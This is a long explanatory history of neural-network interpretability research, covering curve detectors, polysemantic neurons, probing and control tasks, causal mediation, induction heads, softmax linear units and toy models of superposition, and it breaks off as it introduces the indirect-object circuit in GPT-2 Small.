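In a simplified example, a curve passes through three positions in the grid, and each position has a weight of 1 from the matching earlier detector and −1 from the opposite one. If the matching detector has an activation of 2 at all three positions, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If one piece bends the other way, the sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If all three do, the sum is −6 and the ReLU turns it into 0. The real circuit has many more weights, but it likewise adds up evidence for a curve and subtracts evidence against it.

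The same arrangement repeats for the other orientations, with the weights rotated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this pattern equivariance and found it in many other families of neurons. Equivariance makes a network much easier to understand, because a researcher who understands one member of a family largely understands the others. But the group chose the four curve detectors in its main diagram because they had clean weights and were 90 degrees apart. The diagrams also left out many small weights, and the general method of drawing them ignored a ReLU between two steps of the calculation.

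To test the idea, the group trained a new network and forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. If rotated families were a natural way to process images, this network should learn similar families. It learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur, although it classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it. The researchers counted the result as a successful prediction, which mattered to them because they worried that qualitative research made it easy to fool themselves.

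The most demanding test was to build the curve detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using what they had learned about how InceptionV1 combines lines into curves. They then showed both networks drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, and the activations of the artificial neurons were close to those of the originals. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write the weights by hand a very high standard of understanding. The test is good evidence that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but it can't rule out that the original neurons have a rare second function, because the drawings contained only curves.

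The team had expected to need a week to understand ten curve detectors, out of InceptionV1's thousands of neurons, but spent months on them. The researchers said that they had understood the basics at first glance and that most neuron families would not need such close study. In that case, explanations of most of the network would rest on much weaker evidence than the explanation of the curve detectors.

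### Features nobody had expected

High-low frequency detectors were a better test than curve detectors of whether the method could turn up something new. Curve detectors were a natural thing to look for, so a skeptic could say that the researchers had found what they wanted to find. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They puzzled the team at first, but Olah and colleagues came to think that they help to find the edges of objects, since a photograph's background is often out of focus. A simple circuit produces them by combining a group of neurons that respond to fine detail with a group that respond to smooth areas, with positive weights on opposite sides of the patch.

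The Clarity team also studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people, including one that responded both to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

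These neurons respond to varied images, but a person can see what the images have in common. The connection between words and pictures also made CLIP easy to fool. When the team stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified it as an iPod.

### Neuron 4e:55 and the problem of polysemantic neurons

Some neurons responded to things with no apparent connection. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already shown one in 2017. When they generated images to activate neuron 4e:55 (neuron 55 of layer 4e) in InceptionV1 and penalized similarity among the images, they got cats, foxes and cars. They wrote that such cases suggested neurons were "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks.

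In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues considered whether neuron 4e:55 was detecting something that cats and cars share. But the generated images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the group treated the neuron as polysemantic. Other researchers returned to this interpretation in 2026.

Such a neuron undermines the method that worked for curves. If a later neuron has a positive weight from a curve detector, a researcher can conclude that curves are evidence for whatever the later neuron detects. A positive weight from 4e:55 could mean that the evidence is a cat's face, a cat's legs or a car. The researcher has to look at other neurons to find out which, and those may be polysemantic too.

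This did not seem to be a rare accident. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars from their wheels and windows. They expected the next layer to contain a better car detector, but the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The group attributed this to superposition.

The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions and not necessarily to neurons, allowed for polysemantic neurons. Even if every neuron were polysemantic, some other set of directions might each have a single meaning. But in 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed. *Zoom In* proposed either "unfolding" a trained network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature, or training networks so that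 polysemantic neurons did not form. The group did not yet have a working method for either and called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the whole approach.

### The pause at Distill and the departures from OpenAI

In July 2021, Distill's editors announced in *Distill Hiatus* that the journal would stop publishing for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. They were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams and writing. They were also advising authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors.

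Distill's editors had hoped that formal publication would persuade universities and other institutions to take unusual articles seriously. Four years later, they thought that open-minded institutions would have done so anyway and that the others had not changed their views. They now believed that most authors should publish such work on their own websites. Existing threads could continue, but the Circuits thread was no longer part of an active journal.

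By then, Olah had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led research there, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues left around the same time. They and Olah founded Anthropic in 2021, while Goh and some other members of the Clarity team stayed at OpenAI.

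## The separate tradition in language processing

Computational linguists had been studying the internals of language models for several years when Olah's group turned from images to text. By 2016 they were publishing analyses of what recurrent networks had learned about grammar. Interest grew when transformers such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, began to get the top scores on the standard language tests.

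Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history by two people from this tradition. That changed in November 2018 with the first BlackboxNLP workshop (NLP stands for natural language processing). It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In July 2020, four months after *Zoom In* appeared, the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability.

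### Probes and the control-task objection

The probe was one of the tradition's most common tools. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran about 40,000 sentences through ELMo, a recurrent language model, and saved the first layer's activations for each word. Linguists had already labeled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang then trained a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by learned weights to get a score for each label. On new sentences, it chose the right label for 97.2 percent of words.

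This seems to show that ELMo represents parts of speech, but the probe is also trained, and with enough examples it could memorize that "dog" is usually a noun. To measure how well a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang devised a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe has to learn these labels by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

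| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

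Selectivity also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, where the linear probe scored 96.6 percent. But selectivity was higher in the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer might just make it easier to identify the word.

Other researchers questioned the control task itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. Each random label depends on the word, and activations usually carry the word's identity, so they can help with random labels, contrary to the control task's assumption.

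Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced probe accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to memorize the labels. They reported that this measure did not require careful probe tuning.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model does not use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a small network designed so that this happens.

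### Heads and layers in BERT

Researchers applied probes to BERT and also looked directly at its attention heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many early studies found local features in the lower layers, and some researchers compared the order of BERT's layers to the stages of older language-processing software. Kevin Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT whose attention was a good guide to coreference, that is, to which earlier noun a word like "she" refers to.

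A dispute followed over whether attention explains anything. "Attention is not Explanation" appeared in 2019, as did a reply co-written by Wiegreffe, "Attention is not not Explanation". The two sides disagreed partly about whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model does, or only plausible to people. The same question came up later about circuits.

### A causal mediation experiment

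Medical researchers use causal mediation analysis to find out how a treatment has its effect. A drug may cause headaches, for example, which lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. They treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. One of their examples works as follows:

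1. Give the model "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
3. Go back to "nurse", but set one component to the value it had when the model read "man". The change in the ratio is the indirect effect, which passes through this component.
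4. Use "man" again, but hold the component at its "nurse" value. The change is now the direct effect, which bypasses the component.

If step 3 raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, so this component alone would account for very little of the total effect. Researchers now call step 3 activation patching.

Over 2,873 sentences of this kind, the average total effect in GPT-2 Small was about 112. In a copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training.

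To study attention heads, the team used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". They compared the probabilities of a continuation that fits the nurse ("was caring") and one that fits the farmer ("was screaming"). Intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. One influential head attended to the person the stereotype suggested, and a second attended to the other person. When the team intervened on neurons instead, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

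The experiment located the components that carry the bias, which a probe can't do, but it didn't show how those components compute their outputs. Researchers tracing circuits in transformers in 2022 and 2023 used closely related interventions.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They wrote the algorithm down, guessed which activations correspond to its intermediate steps, and tested the guess by swapping those activations between inputs.

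They illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might suspect that it adds the first two, then the third, and that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, saves those neurons' activations, and inserts them while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If the guess is right, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the third number, the algorithm is a correct simplified description of the network. They call this relationship causal abstraction.

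They applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, as "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT got 88.5 percent of a difficult test set right, while a recurrent network got 46.3 percent. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed an algorithm from logic that works out the relation between matching phrases and then combines the results, but they showed no sign of this algorithm in the recurrent network.

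This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, but someone has to propose the algorithm first. Here it came from logic and linguistics, whereas the Circuits researchers had started from neurons and weights and worked out the algorithm afterwards.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Most early studies of transformers concentrated on attention, although the MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Each neuron has a set of input weights, which they called its key, and a set of output weights, which they called its value. The key determines which texts activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the stream:

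MLP output = activation₁ × value₁ + activation₂ × value₂ + … + bias

The team sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of text that most strongly activated each one. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes", and neurons in upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows.

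To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the weights that the model uses to turn its final stream into scores for each word. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of values gave their highest score to the word that came next in the text that most activated the neuron, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guessing. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

The students saw only the strongest activations, and they often found several patterns per neuron, which may mean that many neurons were polysemantic. Hundreds of neurons were active at once in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's. Even so, researchers still use this account of MLPs, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it.

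### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly to win over skeptics. He later recalled that a senior colleague at Google had dismissed the whole field of interpretability because of saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in image research. But language researchers were already studying attention heads and neurons and intervening on them when the Circuits researchers moved to language in 2021, so the name did not mark a new method there.

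Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word came to identify this community as much as its methods. They distinguish four meanings, which give different answers for two of the studies above:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Vig and colleagues on gender bias | Hewitt and Liang on probes |
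|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the newer community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even narrower technical definition of "mechanistic interpretability" that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This definition would exclude most early work by the people who made the term popular.

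### The dispute over rediscovery

In 2023, several language researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were ignoring their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of the gender-bias study, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel made a similar complaint about a post on autoencoders.

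The complaints were also about where the newcomers published. Until mid-2023, most of their work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, where no reviewer could require them to add missing citations. Some newcomers opposed formal publication because they thought it could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the newer community existed.

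Saphra and Wiegreffe give several examples of overlapping methods:

- Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in GPT models. The groups led by Vig and Geiger had both used the technique in 2020.
- The "logit lens", from a 2020 forum post, converts a model's intermediate activations into scores for each word. Geva and colleagues did much the same with MLP values that year, and Saphra and Wiegreffe see the method as a relative of the probe.
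- Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, resemble the arithmetic that researchers did with word representations in 2013. A well-known example is that "king" − "man" + "woman" gives a result close to "queen".
- Language researchers were building sparse, readable word representations by 2018, several years before sparse autoencoders became popular.

The newcomers replied that they had a different aim. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the newcomers thought that detailed mechanistic explanations gave a deeper understanding of a model's behavior. Anthropic defined the field in 2021 as reverse engineering the computations of transformers in detail, which most probing studies did not attempt. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas earlier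 studies had mostly described heads one at a time.

This reply is a good defense of the circuit research, but it does not excuse the missing citations. A researcher who wants to recover a whole algorithm still benefits from knowing that others have tested one of the tools and found its flaws. The reply also became less convincing as the newer community took up linear probes and even saliency methods, which the term "mechanistic interpretability" had originally excluded.

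### How far the two groups merged

By 2024, the groups had begun to mix. Geva and Geiger worked with Nanda to help organize that year's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Many language researchers adopted the label, partly because students and funders were looking for it. But at BlackboxNLP that November, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the newer community rarely attended that workshop or the ACL conferences, despite invitations.

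The merger of the two traditions is clearer in their methods than in their meetings. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey presents control tasks as a standard part of mechanistic interpretability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the activations that models produce while reasoning step by step. The probes might only have been detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

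Researchers now use the term very loosely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing is often classed as mechanistic, although it is older than the term. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deliberately include earlier work on language and images under it. Such loose usage makes the field hard to measure. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a database of academic publications for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found 23 works from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They explain that the count is low because much of the research is on blogs and many people who do similar work do not use the term. Some researchers now call the original goal of reverse engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

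## Anthropic turns to language models, 2021 to 2022

Olah's new team at Anthropic spent 2021 trying to apply the Circuits approach to transformers. Olah led the project and was the only one of its authors who had also co-written *Zoom In*. He and three colleagues did most of the research. Nelson Elhage built the software and trained the small models, Catherine Olsson examined dozens of neurons and attention heads, and Neel Nanda worked on how heads combine.

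The team published its first paper in December 2021 on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It would previously have submitted to Distill, but Distill had stopped publishing, so the team followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who had made websites for his research projects. A website also allowed interactive diagrams, in which readers could select a word and see which earlier words an attention head attended to. The team released exercises, informal videos and some of its software with the paper. No journal reviewed the articles, but the team asked outside researchers to comment on drafts and sometimes added replications and corrections after publication.

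### Transformers with only attention

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas the large language model GPT-3 had 96 layers with MLPs. They left MLPs out largely because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness. They also acknowledged that most of their mathematics was not new.

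A transformer with no layers converts the current token into a list of numbers, then converts that list directly into scores for the next token. No information moves between positions, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers still contain this direct path, because the initial list stays in the residual stream.

One layer of attention heads adds a term for each head:

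scores for the next token = effect of the current token + effect of head 1 + effect of head 2 + …

A head's effect depends on two separate calculations, which Elhage and colleagues called the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it could attend to, and gives a larger share of its attention to tokens whose keys match the query better. The OV circuit determines how a token changes the scores once the head attends to it. In a one-layer model, each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers can read these tables without running the model on any text.

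Together, the tables describe rules that involve three tokens. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". Because each rule is split between two tables, a head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The researchers often found such errors in the tables, and were pleased that a model's weights could explain a failure that looked incomprehensible from outside.

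Most attention heads in the one-layer models mainly copied, making the tokens they attended to more likely to come next. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model did this to a significant extent.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They knew what each entry meant and how the model used it, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind.

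### How two heads make an induction head

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written to the residual stream. This lets the model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, which a one-layer model cannot do. The researchers called the second-layer heads that do this induction heads. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

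Take the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", and treat each word as one token. The circuit needs two heads. The first is a previous-token head in layer one, which attends to the token just before each position and copies its identity forward:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | Nothing useful, since no word comes before it |
| 2 | Dursley | "The token before this one is Mrs" |
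| 3 | saw | "The token before this one is Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | "The token before this one is saw" |

The induction head in layer two then works at position 4:

1. Its query comes from the current token, "Mrs".
2. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2.
3. It attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the score of "Dursley".

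If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

The rule works for any A and B, so the model does not need to have seen the pair in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others does not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights and found that, in each induction head, the QK circuit favored matching tokens and the OV circuit favored copying, as the explanation required.

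An induction head's attention pattern shows that the head found the earlier "Dursley", but not how. The previous-token head's pattern looks trivial by itself. Attention patterns are informative, but researchers can misunderstand both heads unless they also examine the connection between them. This is a concrete example of the problem in the earlier dispute over attention as explanation.

The team later found a bug in the software behind its diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also used another head that attends to the last several tokens. This made the circuit somewhat more complicated than the simplest version.

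Elhage and colleagues concluded that their method could explain less than a third of an ordinary transformer, because MLPs hold two-thirds of its weights and many of its attention heads interact with the MLPs.

### The claim about in-context learning

Language models can adapt to a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. For example, they can translate new sentences after seeing a few translated examples. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They suggested that heads in large models follow a looser version of the induction rule, looking for earlier text similar to the current token and predicting something similar to what followed it.

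"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its average loss on the 500th. Loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. A larger drop in loss between the two positions means that the model makes better use of the earlier text.

The researchers trained or examined 34 transformers and saved copies at intervals during training. In models with more than one layer, the improvement in prediction from the 50th token to the 500th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. An improvement of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The improvement then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar in small and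 large models.

Induction heads appeared in the same period, which the researchers called a phase change. It was also visible as the only bump in the overall loss during training. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes. Later work studied why the change is so sudden. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis.

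As expected, after the phase change the models were better at completing repeated occurrences of "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Six lines of evidence

Induction heads could appear at the same time as other changes in a model without causing them. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. For large models, the researchers also had only about 15 saved copies from training, so two changes could seem to coincide by chance.

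They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In the modified models, each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. A single head could now also do the job of the previous-token head, so even a one-layer model could have induction heads. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier.

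The researchers also removed heads from trained models one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models.

For large models, they instead looked for induction heads that did more than copy. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, one head that copied repeated random tokens also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head worked on a made-up task with lines like "April frog: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words. It was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a color and an animal, and 3 for a color and a fruit. The head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These cases show that induction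 heads can do more abstract work, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

The last two arguments were less direct. Given their known mechanism, induction heads should improve predictions later in a text, where there are more earlier cases to copy from. Large models also resembled small ones in every measurement, so the same mechanism might operate in both.

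Olsson and colleagues rated each line of evidence themselves. Their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning were:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making them easier to form shifts the improvement | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
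| Removing them reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No rating |
| They can also do abstract matching | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| Their mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Large models resemble small ones | No rating | No rating | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

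They were more confident that induction heads contribute at least something, rating the evidence as strong in both kinds of small model and medium in large ones.

The overall rating of "medium" for large models seems generous, since the only rating that high in the column comes from a correlation. The abstract more cautiously described the evidence as "preliminary and indirect". The researchers also explained that the claim could be false because large models have more heads, so other combinations of heads could form during the phase change and together matter more than induction heads. Later tests supported a version of this concern. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on a different kind of head.

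### Softmax linear units

The team still could not interpret the MLPs. Many MLP neurons were polysemantic, and the problem seemed worse than in image networks. The team suspected that superposition was the cause. If so, polysemantic neurons helped the network and would be hard to remove without making it less capable.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues described two general ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could build models that have less of it, or they could try to separate the features after training. The team tried the first because avoiding superposition seemed easier than undoing it.

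They replaced the rule that MLP neurons apply to their sums. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each sum by its softmax share, so the neurons in a layer compete with one another:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If four neurons have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the activations are still about 4, 0, 0 and 0. If the sums are 1, 1, 1 and 1, each activation falls to ¼. The rule largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron and weakens one that is spread over many neurons.

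With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations, removed this loss in performance when added after the SoLU.

To test whether the neurons were easier to understand, three of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each, and counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35 percent in the ordinary versions. The team could now find neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, as well as one that responded to numbers only when they counted people. The gain was smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers, where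 42 percent of neurons were interpretable, compared with 33 percent in the ordinary version.

The rescaling step also caused a problem. The SoLU shrinks the activations of a feature spread over many neurons, but layer normalization can enlarge them again before they reach the next part of the network. One researcher sorted about a thousand pieces of text for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the rescaling. The check was informal, since the researcher knew which examples were which, but it suggested that the SoLU had made some features easier to see while hiding others. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly think they had found every feature.

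The team took the result as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when the network could not easily spread features across neurons and recovered when it could. They later lost confidence in the interpretability test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several meanings when weakly active. The earlier study of curve detectors had also found weak activations much harder to explain.

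### A small model of superposition

Nobody had yet shown clearly that a neural network stores features in superposition. In a real network, researchers don't know what the features are, so they can't count them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability S, which the researchers called its sparsity. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

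compressed list: h = Wx

reconstruction: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. The column is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and it measures how far h lies along each feature's direction. The bias b is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error for each feature multiplied by that feature's importance, I:

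loss = sum of I × (x − x′)² over all features and inputs

Consider two equally important features and only one number to store them in. The network could give that number to one feature and lose the other. Or it could store both, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0:

- If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, then h = 1. Reading it back gives 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 1 and 0.
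- If only the second is present, then h = −1. Reading it back gives −1 and 1, which becomes 0 and 1, also correct.
- If both are present, then h = 1 − 1 = 0, and the network loses both.

If each of two features is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 1 percent of the time. Storing both in one dimension therefore causes errors in 1 percent of inputs, while storing only one loses the other in 10 percent. If both features are always present, storing both always causes errors, so superposition is worthwhile only when features are sparse. The ReLU is also necessary, because without it the −1 that one feature produces in the other's output would remain as an error. The researchers trained the same network without the ReLU, and it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

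Importance affects which features the network stores and how. The team trained networks with two features and one dimension while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The network either ignored the second feature, stored both in superposition, or used its one dimension for the second feature alone. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

### Five features in two dimensions

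Elhage and colleagues found that when a network had only two dimensions for five features of different importance, the arrangement depended on sparsity. When all features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and ignored the least important. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

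Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose that each direction has length 1 and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Reading along the five directions then gives about:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers. The two readings of 0.31 are interference, meaning the first feature looks like weak versions of its neighbors. A bias of −0.31 would remove them but would also lower the first reading to 0.69. The network can correct for this by making the directions slightly longer. If several features are present at once, their interference adds up, so the pentagon works well only when features are rare.

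In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features also formed triangles, tetrahedrons and other regular shapes. The team thought this might be "too elegant to be true" and partly a product of the toy model. Even without such neat shapes, a network could store far more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate a little interference between features. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

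The team also found that small networks could compute with features in superposition, in this case taking their absolute values. They suggested that real networks may be approximate versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. This fitted their preferred working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron.

The experiment showed that superposition can occur and explained when it is useful, but it did not establish that superposition causes the polysemantic neurons in language models. The researchers had built sparse, separate features into the data, and wrote that it was "very unclear" what carried over to real networks. The hypothesis still guided much of the later research, although other researchers had proposed competing theories by February 2023 and challenged it again in 2026.

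If the superposition hypothesis is correct, a layer has more features than axes, so no set of axes can separate all of its features. Researchers who could not prevent superposition would have to look for a larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had already shown that a list of numbers can often be recovered from a shorter one if most of the original numbers are zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) later used a sparse autoencoder to search for such directions in a one-layer transformer.

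## Circuits found by hand and the first attempts to scale up, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic had found induction heads in very small models it trained for the purpose. In 2022, researchers elsewhere began tracing circuits in unsimplified language models and in networks small enough to explain completely.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

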